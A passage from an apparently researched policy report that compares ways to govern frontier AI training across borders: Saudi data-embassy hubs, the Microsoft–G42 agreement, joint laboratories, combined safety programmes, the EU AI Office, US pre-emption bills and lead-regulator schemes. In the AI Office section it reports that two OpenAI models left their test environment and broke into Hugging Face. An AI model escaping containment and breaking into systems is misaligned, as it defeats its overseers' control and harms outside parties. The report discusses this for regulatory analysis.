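| Saudi intervention | Emergencies such as a fire | As for private hubs, unless the treaty differs | To protect vital Saudi interests |

The virtual hub departs furthest from ordinary practice. A court in the customer's country could order the disclosure or preservation of data held in Saudi Arabia, and Saudi authorities would help enforce the order once it was final (O'Connell 2025, *KSA*). Normally a government has to ask the host state each time it wants evidence from a foreign data centre. Saudi Arabia would have agreed in advance, although it could still refuse in order to protect its vital interests.

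CMS finds that the draft hints at diplomatic-style immunities for extended hubs but does not grant them as plainly as it does for private hubs. A company's activities outside its hub would normally remain under Saudi law, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025).

Saudi Arabia could also end any of these arrangements to protect its security or sovereignty, or if it cut diplomatic relations with the other country. Pinsent Masons reports that customers would then have at least 120 days to move their data and services elsewhere. A developer whose training run took longer than that might have to stop and restart it in another country.

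The public consultation closed in May 2025, and the draft had not become law when CMS last updated *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Despite its title, the draft contains no system for regulating AI, according to the same guide. Saudi Arabia has since issued its own AI policies, including a National AI Risk Management Framework listed in DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026). It is unclear whether these policies would apply inside a hub under foreign law.

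### Would AI safety duties come with the foreign law?

Foreign safety duties would apply in the hub only if the foreign country had such duties and had written them to cover what happens there. If the hypothetical company's Gulf host is Saudi Arabia, the draft becomes law and the company rents space in a virtual hub under American law, the hub would add no new safety duty, because California's AI law already applies to the company wherever it trains. A French company in the same hub would still be subject to EU law, but most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer releases the model in Europe, so the training run itself would face little more regulation than before.

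The hub could still make existing duties easier to enforce. According to Al Tamimi & Company's summary, the draft would let the customer's country oversee, investigate and enforce its rules on the customer's content. If "content" includes model weights and training records, Californian officials might obtain evidence in Saudi Arabia that they could not otherwise reach. It is less certain that they could enter the building to watch a training run, because the draft covers data, not how customers use the computers.

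A hub under British law would be more worrying. Britain has no statute on frontier AI, so its law would place no AI safety duties on the developer, and Saudi Arabia would have agreed to leave the hub's contents to British law. Al Tamimi & Company notes that the operator of an extended hub would have to follow best practice in cybersecurity and data protection, and that Britain would have to ensure it did. The site might therefore be well protected against hackers, but neither country would have to check whether a model trained there could help someone build a weapon.

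The two governments could prevent this in the treaty that an extended hub requires by naming the AI safety standard that applies, giving one country's inspectors access, and stating who can halt a training run. They could also borrow CERN's rule that host-state law applies wherever the site has no rule of its own. A virtual hub may have no treaty, in which case Saudi Arabia would have to make these terms a condition of approving the operator.

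### Microsoft's contract with G42

Computer Weekly reported that some analysts thought the Saudi draft was partly a way to get American AI chips, since it would keep American companies' computers under American law. The United Arab Emirates had already tried to reassure Washington through a contract. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose links with Chinese firms had worried American officials.

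Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is between the two companies, which drafted it in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. The companies promised to follow American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. American standards could therefore apply to G42's work in Abu Dhabi without any change in Emirati law.

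Microsoft and G42 announced their agreement without publishing its text. Most public information about enforcement comes from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft would not have to sue in the Emirates, and most countries, including the Emirates, have agreed by treaty to enforce foreign arbitration awards. But arbitration is usually confidential, so the public might never learn of a breach or a penalty.

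Microsoft also has reasons to avoid enforcing the contract strictly. It owns part of G42, so a heavy penalty would hurt its own investment, and Smith joined G42's board. The US government can separately put pressure on both companies by refusing export licences for chips. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had received American licences to ship the Emirates chips equivalent to more than 80,000 of Nvidia's older A100s. The licences suggest that American officials were satisfied with Microsoft's security measures, but are not evidence that anyone had checked the safety of G42's models.

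Because the terms on responsible AI are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they require tests for catastrophic risks or mainly cover matters such as screening customers. To use such a contract for safety, a government could ask the invented company and its Gulf data centre to publish the safety terms and give an independent assessor access. The government would also need its own right to enforce the contract. Otherwise the two companies might ignore a breach or agree to weaken the terms, and people harmed by the model would normally have no claim under the contract.

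### Proposals for a joint AI laboratory

People who call for a "CERN for AI" are usually thinking of CERN's size and public funding, not its legal status. European officials have compared RAISE, an EU pilot that began in November 2025, to CERN. RAISE is a virtual institute that pools money, computing power and researchers from existing institutions. Those institutions remain under their usual national and EU laws, so the question of a special regime for a shared site hardly arises.

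Other proposals would create an international laboratory. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues suggest an AI Safety Project, modelled partly on CERN and ITER, to study safety using models that companies agree to share, though they warn that companies may hesitate for security reasons. They also describe a separate organisation that could set international standards and monitor compliance. But they do not name a host state for the Project, settle whether that state's law would apply to it, or discuss immunity for its staff and premises.

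Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further in a 2023 paper proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) MAGIC would be a highly secure laboratory and the only one in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The researchers acknowledge that they don't cover the legislation needed to enforce the ban on everyone else. They also don't specify which country's safety law would apply inside the laboratory. Because no one else would be working on comparable systems, governments might struggle to find independent experts who could inspect the laboratory.

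*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and three co-authors, proposes an international commission to oversee AI, a tribunal to settle disputes and a joint laboratory called GUARD. The commission would be separate from the laboratory, so the laboratory would not have to supervise itself. The tribunal would suit disputes between governments, but a neighbour or employee harmed by the laboratory would also need to know whether the host state's courts could hear a claim.

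ITER and CERN both rely on safety law that predates them, so copying either model would not by itself fill these gaps. ITER follows French nuclear law, and CERN's host states compare its safety rules with their own. If a joint AI laboratory were in a country without AI safety law, it would have no such law to follow, and inspectors could not use one to judge the laboratory's rules. The founding treaty would therefore have to contain a standard or adopt one from elsewhere, such as the EU's.

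Hold points would be easier to apply to an AI project. The laboratory could be required to get permission before it starts a large training run, lets staff use the model for real work, or releases it. Publishing a model's weights is at least as hard to reverse as ITER's welding, because anyone can keep a copy.

Inspecting an AI laboratory would be more delicate than inspecting ITER, where officials mostly examine concrete, steel and paperwork, because an inspector with full access to an AI model could copy it for a rival government. Inspectors could run their tests on the laboratory's own computers and take away only the results, but they would have to trust that they were testing the right model.

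Immunity could also undermine rules outside the site. The AI Act exempts international organisations only for certain kinds of cooperation on law enforcement and justice, so a joint laboratory that offered its model in Europe would probably have the same duties as a company. But if the EU and its member states had granted it immunities like CERN's, the Commission might be unable to collect a fine. The founding governments could avoid this by limiting the immunity to research on the site, so that it does not cover models the laboratory supplies to the public.

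## Would applying the strictest country's rules work for AI?

A developer can adopt the strictest standard on its own, without the treaty that a shared laboratory needs. This works well for duties that can be combined, such as testing a model for more kinds of danger. But no country has the strictest rule on every point, so the developer would have to assemble a standard from several laws and could choose the parts that suit it. Large developers already use one safety framework for both California and the EU, though some offer different products in different regions.

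### One programme from several laws

For the European parts of its programme, the invented company would rely mostly on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document explaining how developers can meet the AI Act's broadly worded duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta has not, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act. Most of the combined programme comes from METR's (2026) comparison of the Code and the three American state laws.

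| Duty | Strictest version | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Report an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | All three states |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 72 hours | New York, Illinois |
| Report serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days | EU Code |
| Report the theft of model weights | Within 5 days | EU Code |
| Report serious harm to one person's health | Within 15 days | EU Code |
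| Outside testing | Independent evaluators for each new model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe | EU Code |
| Audit | Every year | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Model report | A full report for the EU's AI Office and a public one | EU Code and all three states |
| Internal use | Risk summaries every three months | All three states |

A short deadline achieves little if the duty to report begins only after someone is hurt. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes incidents in which a developer sees the warning sign but not the harm, as when it may notice that its model has helped a user with a weapon but never learn whether the user built one. The programme therefore needs the earliest reporting trigger as well as the shortest deadline.

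Suppose the company discovers on a Monday that thieves have copied its model. The state laws don't require a report for the theft alone, while the Code allows until Saturday. If the company combined the Code's trigger with New York's deadline, it would report by Thursday, sooner than any of these laws requires.

### Rules that the company cannot rank

Some rules are stricter only in certain cases. American frontier AI laws and bills generally require developers to keep compliance records for as long as a model is in use plus five years, while the AI Act requires ten years, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The American period is therefore longer only for models that are in use for more than five years.

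The lists of risks also differ. The Code includes harmful manipulation, such as large-scale campaigns to influence voters, but the state laws do not. The state laws list crimes that a model might commit without human oversight, including extortion and theft. The company would have to merge the lists because each includes risks that the other omits.

Disclosure rules are harder to compare. The states make a large developer publish its safety framework. Under the Code, the developer must give the full version to the AI Office but publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. The public therefore learns more under the American approach, although officials may learn more under the European one. Publishing everything would not necessarily be stricter, since details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* exempts incident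 reports from the state's freedom-of-information law. The company could give regulators the full documents and publish an edited version, but it would have to decide what to remove.

The company would need both the Illinois audit, which covers procedures, and the Code's outside evaluation, which tests the model itself. The evaluators would ideally have at least 20 working days of access before release. Qualified people are scarce. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

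A combined programme would save work but not produce one approval valid everywhere. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) proposes a common structure that lets a company reuse its evidence under several sets of rules, but cautions that certification under an international standard does not prove compliance with the AI Act.

Combining the best existing practices would also leave gaps in a programme. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice among them would reach 54%, three times the median score. The paper compared companies' promises, not laws, but its result suggests that the gaps would be large.

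### Why a company might follow EU rules everywhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Companies may follow the rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two, and other governments may copy the rules. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes the Brussels effect from a law's own extraterritorial reach. If the invented company tests its model because it sells in Europe, it is obeying a law that applies to it. If it also gives Koreans the same protection without having to, that is the Brussels effect.

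*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) sets out Bradford's conditions for the Brussels effect. The EU needs a large market, officials able to enforce its rules, and a willingness to set strict ones. Companies must also be unable to avoid the rules by moving their business elsewhere, and must find it difficult or expensive to separate their European products from the rest.

AI meets the last condition only in part. Few companies would pay for a second training run to satisfy one market's rules, and once a company has tested a model for Europe, it can use the results everywhere. But a company can cheaply switch off a feature, change a filter or refuse customers in one country. European rules on training and testing are therefore more likely to spread than rules on how a finished product behaves.

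Crum doubts that the AI Act will have the same influence as the GDPR. Privacy law had long precedents, whereas governments are still learning what AI's risks are, and much of the Act leaves details for later. Crum expects regulators to borrow from one another rather than all follow the EU.

### What developers' frameworks show

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the framework that California requires and the company's public summary under the EU Code. It covers harmful manipulation, which California's law does not mention. Anthropic's compliance framework has changed in the same direction. The risks Anthropic listed when it described the framework in December 2025 did not include manipulation, but those on its transparency page by July 2026 did.

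This looks like a modest Brussels effect. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit the risk better than testing before release. Its promise to update a model's report when new evidence undermines the safety case applies only to models covered by the AI Act. This limit may exclude few models in practice, because the Act covers a model sold in both Europe and America.

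Companies also had safety frameworks before the law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first to September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. CSIS attributes the similarity between American and European rules to "coevolution", in which the same companies, researchers and campaign groups advised several governments. On this account, the EU partly wrote down what developers were already doing.

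*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies still used the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, but only the French developer Mistral referred explicitly to the AI Act. The research predates the Commission's power to fine these developers, and companies would probably not describe most safety measures in a privacy policy.

Few governments have copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru, which has passed two similar laws, and finds similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. A company can still follow EU rules in a country that has not adopted them.

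### Different products for different regions

A company can easily withhold a product from some devices in one market, as Apple's plans for its assistant Siri AI show. In June 2026 Apple said it would not launch the assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms give rivals equal access. Europeans could still use it on Macs and Apple's headsets, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*. The law's access duties apply to Apple's phone and tablet software but not to its Mac and headset software.

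Apple said the European Commission wanted it to give other assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections. A Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the law prevented the launch and that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption, as Chan (2026) reported in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*. The case shows that Apple could separate the EU from its other markets, but not that the law forced it to.

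Other companies have changed their products. After Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added an age check for new Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. Meta launched its assistant in the EU in March 2025, months later than planned, and at first offered only text conversations.

A government can also divide the market. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the United States used export controls to block non-citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A company cannot turn such an order into a worldwide safety standard, because the order is meant to treat people differently by nationality.

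These cases concerned competition, privacy and national security. None shows a developer testing less thoroughly for catastrophic risks outside Europe.

### Who bears the risk

In a drug trial, the risks fall mostly on participants at the trial's own hospitals, and each country can refuse to let its patients take part. AI developers cannot confine the risks in this way. Someone could use the model, or a stolen copy, to help make a dangerous virus. The outbreak could reach countries that had no chance to refuse because the company has no staff, computers or customers there.

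A hypothetical example strengthens the case for a common minimum standard. Ten countries have one AI developer each. Strict rules in nine of them keep each developer's yearly chance of causing a worldwide disaster to 0.1%, while weak rules in the tenth leave it at 2%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 2.9%. Halving the risk in the nine strict countries would reduce this only to 2.4%, but bringing the tenth up to their current standard would reduce it to 1%.

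The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why weak rules elsewhere matter to people in strict countries. Voluntary adoption also has a limit, because the tenth developer might sell only at home. Its project would then involve no strict country, so it would have no stricter rule to adopt.

Because AI's harms can spread across borders, any one government has a weaker claim to set the standard alone. The EU has about 450 million people, less than 6% of the world's population. Everyone else would bear the risks if its rules were too weak, and might also lose out if they were too strict. A country with few doctors might accept more risk from a medical model than Germany would. Defenders of the AZT trials argued similarly that poor countries should judge for themselves which studies they needed. CSIS notes that voices from the Global South are "conspicuously absent" from the process that shaped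 the American and European rules.

Governments could agree more easily on a minimum standard limited to cross-border harms that nearly all of them want to prevent. Almost every country has joined the treaty banning biological weapons, so a duty to test whether a model helps people make such weapons should be relatively uncontroversial. Governments agree much less about what counts as political manipulation.

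### Cost, legitimacy and badly aimed rules

Critics of a strict standard worry about small developers, which have fewer lawyers and testers. The state laws reserve most duties for large developers, and Anthropic has argued that a federal law should do the same. The AI Act has no revenue test, but its systemic-risk threshold excludes most small firms. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run at that threshold costs roughly $13 million. Mistral, which is much smaller than its American rivals, called the Code's rules "manageable", according to Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, though the company said so before it had to follow them.

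Combining laws could remove protections for small developers. If a government combined the EU's low threshold with Illinois's audit requirement, a small developer would have to pay for an audit that Illinois deliberately requires only of large ones. A common standard would need to define who it covers as carefully as what it requires.

A second objection is that one bloc would be making laws for others. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that companies follow EU rules to protect their sales, so their compliance does not make the rules legitimate elsewhere. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how EU rules could spread to a small country. Guatemalan companies that sell to Europe would have to meet EU standards, and would then probably lobby for the same standards at home so that local competitors faced the same costs. Guatemala could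 then adopt rules that its people had no part in writing.

Guatemala's legislature could still refuse, and its people lose nothing when a Californian company tests a model more thoroughly than Guatemalan law requires. This reply is convincing for safety tests but not for rules about speech. China restricts political content more tightly than the other jurisdictions covered here, so a company that followed the strictest rule on every subject would have to censor its model worldwide.

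Strict rules can also miss the main dangers. *Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, compared the AI Act with nine kinds of malicious use. It found that the Act extensively covered only one, state surveillance and oppression, and did not directly cover four others, including biological and chemical weapons. The analysis predates the Omnibus's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children, and it gives little weight to the Code, which requires signatories to assess weapons risks and loss of control. But the Code is voluntary, and its text (in Zacherl's online edition) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

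Even a well-targeted legal duty can produce a weak document. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

### Loopholes closed and opened

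A company that applied the same safety programme everywhere could not reduce its safety obligations by moving its training run. The hypothetical company would have to test the model, protect its weights and report accidents in the Gulf just as it would in California.

The programme could still save money by making regional versions. Suppose it installed a filter against requests for help with cyberattacks only in its European product. A criminal could use the Korean version to attack a hospital in Munich, so Europeans would not get the protection their rules were meant to provide. To prevent harms that cross borders, the programme would need the same safeguards in every version.

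The invented company could also avoid some requirements by keeping the model internal. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only "in some cases", mainly where a model might get around human oversight. The company could write a similar limit into its own programme, although the state laws would still require it to report on the risks of internal use.

The company could also choose which rule counts as strictest. It might describe the Illinois audit as the most demanding outside review, then skip the independent tests in the Code. New York's law contains a possible remedy. The state's AI office can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, but only if the office finds that rule "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" New York's. A regulator, rather than the company, could make the same judgement about each part of a combined programme.

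The strictest standard depends on which countries are involved. If the company withdrew from the EU, it could drop the outside tests, work on manipulation and reporting of stolen weights that fall under the Code, and keep training the same model in the same data centre.

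## Could one lead regulator approve an AI project for every country?

One regulator could lead the safety review of an AI model for several countries, but today none can approve a model for all of them. The EU's AI Office comes closest, because it supervises general-purpose models for all 27 member states, though it does not license the models. In a wider arrangement, the developer's home country would usually be the best-informed lead, but it would have the most reason to protect the developer, so other countries would need a way to object.

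### One office for 27 countries

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only body that enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so a developer has the same regulator in every EU country. It cannot get a more lenient one by opening an office in a particular country, as critics accuse technology companies of doing with Ireland's data regulator.

The office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to correct a problem, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also evaluate a model before release, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But the developer doesn't have to wait for permission to release it. In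 a European drug trial, by contrast, no patient can enrol until the reporting Member State and the other countries involved have finished their review.

The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in products such as medical devices, and systems used by police, border services, courts and banks. If the invented company sold its own chatbot in France, the AI Office would supervise both the chatbot and the model. If a French firm used the model to build a recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise the model and a French authority would supervise the tool.

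The national part of this arrangement is behind schedule. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission which authority would act as their single contact point. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes that a third enforcer, the European Data Protection Supervisor, shares responsibility with the AI Office and the national authorities.

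The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from the public and from firms that build on other companies' models.

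The EU's AI Office may struggle to check the answers it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The break-in happened before the office could enforce the rules, so it doesn't show how well the new powers work. But even with those powers, officials in Brussels will depend heavily on what a Californian company tells them.

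### The American fight over a single regulator

The United States could not easily lead an international review, because it has no federal regulator with a clear legal duty to assess frontier models. California could not take its place, since the US Constitution bars states from making treaties. Members of Congress from both parties now want a federal regulator. They have argued mostly about pre-emption, or whether federal law should override state laws.

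Technology companies want one national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that their trade group, CCIA, estimates the federal budget would be roughly $600 billion better off by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. Few of the 131 state AI laws that CCIA counted as enacted in 2025 dealt with frontier models, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

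Attempts to override state law began in 2025. Broadband Breakfast describes most of the attempts in the table. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) cover the June and September drafts.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | No state AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
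| December 2025 | Executive order | A task force challenges them in court, and states with "onerous" laws lose some broadband funding | The president signed it |
| March 2026 | White House framework | A "minimally burdensome national standard" | It went to Congress as a recommendation |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Overridden for three years | Its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July |
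| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, first version | No new state duties on frontier transparency, audits or incident reports | One sponsor rewrote the clause in November |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Overridden, in return for a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | It has not become law |

The executive order could not cancel a state law by itself, because only Congress or the courts can do that. The later drafts offered federal safety rules in exchange for pre-emption, which some safety advocates thought was too much to concede. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws. In September, the campaign group ARI (2026) and other organisations asked senators for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

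### Three bills in December 2026

Three proposals were current in early December. Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The comparison below relies mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
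|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Not required, but the government could block a dangerous model | Required for advanced models | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |
| Inspection | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal use or release |
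| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would give that regulator the most control over development, including the power to limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and to require human oversight of AI research. It is also the only one with a Republican backer. Its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and by then developers might have released several new generations of models.

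The FRONTIER Act would leave some large developers without continuous outside assessment. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), only a developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier to do this assessment. The invented company, with revenue of $2 billion, would be exempt, though it would need a yearly audit if it had spent $1 billion on AI.

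The bills also differ on whether private firms or officials should do the testing. In a fact sheet on the June draft, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) argued that private verifiers would be more agile than a federal regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines a similar plan, argues instead that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent. Foreign governments would probably rely more readily on officials than on firms paid by the developer, provided they trusted the officials' government.

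None of the bills is close to becoming law. A new Congress starts in January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Meanwhile, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report.

### Who would lead for the invented project?

If the EU is the invented company's largest market, the lead regulator could come from the United States, where the company is based; the Gulf state, where its computers are; or the EU.

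The United States would have the best access to evidence. Its officials could question managers, seize records and examine a model that never leaves the company. They also have more experience than most. By May 2026, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had agreements to test models from five developers before release: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator*, 2026). The government can also stop a model at home, but it has no law made for the purpose. The Office of Rep. Lieu says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against two Anthropic models.

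The home country's weakness as lead regulator is its conflict of interest. It gains jobs, tax revenue and military advantage from its developers, who can lobby it more easily than they can a foreign government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Washington would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Companies may propose legislation, but a lead regulator would have trouble persuading other countries to rely on it if its largest developers had drafted its rules.

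The Gulf state could enter the data centre and cut the power, and its officials could estimate the size of a training run from the electricity used. But they would learn little about what the model could do, because the company's safety researchers and test results are in London and California. The state would have to build a testing team almost from nothing. It would also be reluctant to upset a tenant who could rent computers elsewhere, and it would lose control over the model once the company copied the weights to another country.

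The EU has less stake in an American company's success, and it already has an AI law and an office to enforce it. It can demand evidence by threatening fines or exclusion from its market, but it cannot search an office in California. It would lose most of its influence if the company used the model only internally. The EU is not neutral either, since its officials might want to protect a European developer such as Mistral or hesitate to block a model that European businesses depended on.

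The home country is therefore the best lead in terms of evidence and expertise, and the largest market is better placed to check its work. If the home country had no regulator able to inspect a developer and stop a release, the largest market with such a regulator could lead instead. Under that rule, the EU would lead for the invented company until Congress created a federal regulator with those powers.

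### Why drug trials are easier to share

The government leading a review may see a frontier model as a source of national power, which is rarely how it sees a heart drug. It could approve a risky model because a foreign rival had released a similar one, or classify evidence that other countries needed. It could also be strict for selfish reasons, by denying foreigners access to a model that its own intelligence agencies had already adopted.

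American policy could also change quickly. Bullock describes an American administration that dismissed security worries about AI for months, then reversed its position after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Countries that had accepted American leadership in January would have been relying on a different policy by summer.

When an EU country and a lead regulator disagree over EU law, courts in their shared legal system can rule on it. ITER's members agreed by treaty to obey French nuclear law. But no court or treaty could settle the matter if the US government judged a model safe and the EU judged it dangerous.

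A country that refuses an AI model is also less protected than one that refuses a drug trial, because a model's harms can cross borders. If the EU refused the hypothetical model, the company could still train it in the Gulf, use it in New York and sell it in Seoul. The lead regulator's decisions about training and internal use would therefore matter to countries that had no legal power over either.

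### A lead review with the safeguards of a trial

Governments could copy much of the EU system for clinical trials. A lead regulator would assess dangers that cross borders, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each country would keep its own rules on matters such as privacy, political speech and labelling, just as it checks its own hospitals and consent forms in a clinical trial.

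The company would submit one file that every participating regulator could read. Under the time limits for an uncomplicated trial, the joint assessment and the national decisions would take at most 50 days. The EU Code's recommended 20 working days of outside testing would take more than half of that time, so testing would have to begin before the company applied. The review would also need to cover the start of a large training run and the first serious internal use, because some dangers arise before release.

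A country could reject the lead's approval only on limited grounds:

- It had raised a specific safety concern during the review, and the lead had not resolved it.
- The safeguards failed in local conditions, for example when users wrote in Korean.
- National law banned that kind of system.

A country that missed its deadline would have to accept the lead regulator's conclusion, as with clinical trials. If the lead regulator missed its own deadline, another regulator should take over, because a delay doesn't show that a model is safe.

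Disputes would need a panel of experts from countries with no stake in the developer, which the trial system does not have to provide. An objecting country could keep the model off its market while the panel considered the case. Governments would also have to promise to halt training or internal use if the panel found it too dangerous. Nobody could force the United States to keep such a promise, though other countries could respond by closing their markets to the model.

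The July version of the FRONTIER Act offers a useful precedent for emergencies. A provisional order to suspend a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the government made a new finding of danger. The developer could challenge the order in court. Similar limits would let a country act quickly without using a temporary ban to protect its own industry.

### Loopholes closed and opened

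The hypothetical company would no longer have to prove separately to EU and South Korean regulators that its model could not help someone make a virus. It also could not show one regulator reassuring test results and withhold worse ones from another, since both would read the same file. And it would avoid contradictory orders, such as one country demanding that it give outside researchers full access to the model while another demands that it restrict access for fear of theft.

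But the company might try to choose its lead regulator. If the lead came from the company's home country, the company could set up a new parent in a country with a friendlier regulator while its staff stayed in London and California. The agreement could prevent this by basing the choice on where the ultimate parent, senior managers and main research team are, and by fixing the lead before training begins. A company could still move all three, but that would be very expensive and visible to the other regulators.

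Mistakes would also matter more with a single lead. Suppose three regulators would each detect a certain dangerous flaw 80% of the time. If they worked independently, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If two of them relied on the third, they would miss it 20% of the time. Real regulators would study much of the same evidence from the company, so three reviews would miss more than 0.8% of such flaws. The right to comment would make up part of the difference, but only where the other countries had enough staff to run their own tests.

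The shared file would be a target for spies because it would describe a model's most dangerous abilities and the weaknesses in its safeguards. The lead regulator could keep the most sensitive parts in a secure room for foreign officials to read, but their comments would then take longer. Domestic politics could also delay approvals. If Congress failed to pass a budget and a US lead's testers had to stay at home, customers in Munich and Seoul would have to wait for the model too.

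## Could countries accept each other's AI safety assessments?

Countries could start by accepting each other's incident reports and some test results, but they are far from ready to accept each other's decisions to release a model. The few recognition clauses in AI law are narrow, and there is little sign that anyone has used them. When three government institutes ran the same tests on the same model in 2024, their scores on one test differed by more than nine points. Drug regulators agreed on how to run trials before they began relying on foreign trials, but AI evaluators have only started to write shared rules for testing.

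### Equivalence clauses in AI law

California's frontier AI law, like New York's, lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own. Under *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's rule. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal rule, and any breach of that rule also breaks California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule is no longer substantially equivalent.

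The developer's other duties to California would remain. The clause also covers only federal rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office could not replace one to California. The state does not appear to have designated any federal rules yet, and Congress has passed no incident-reporting law for frontier AI.

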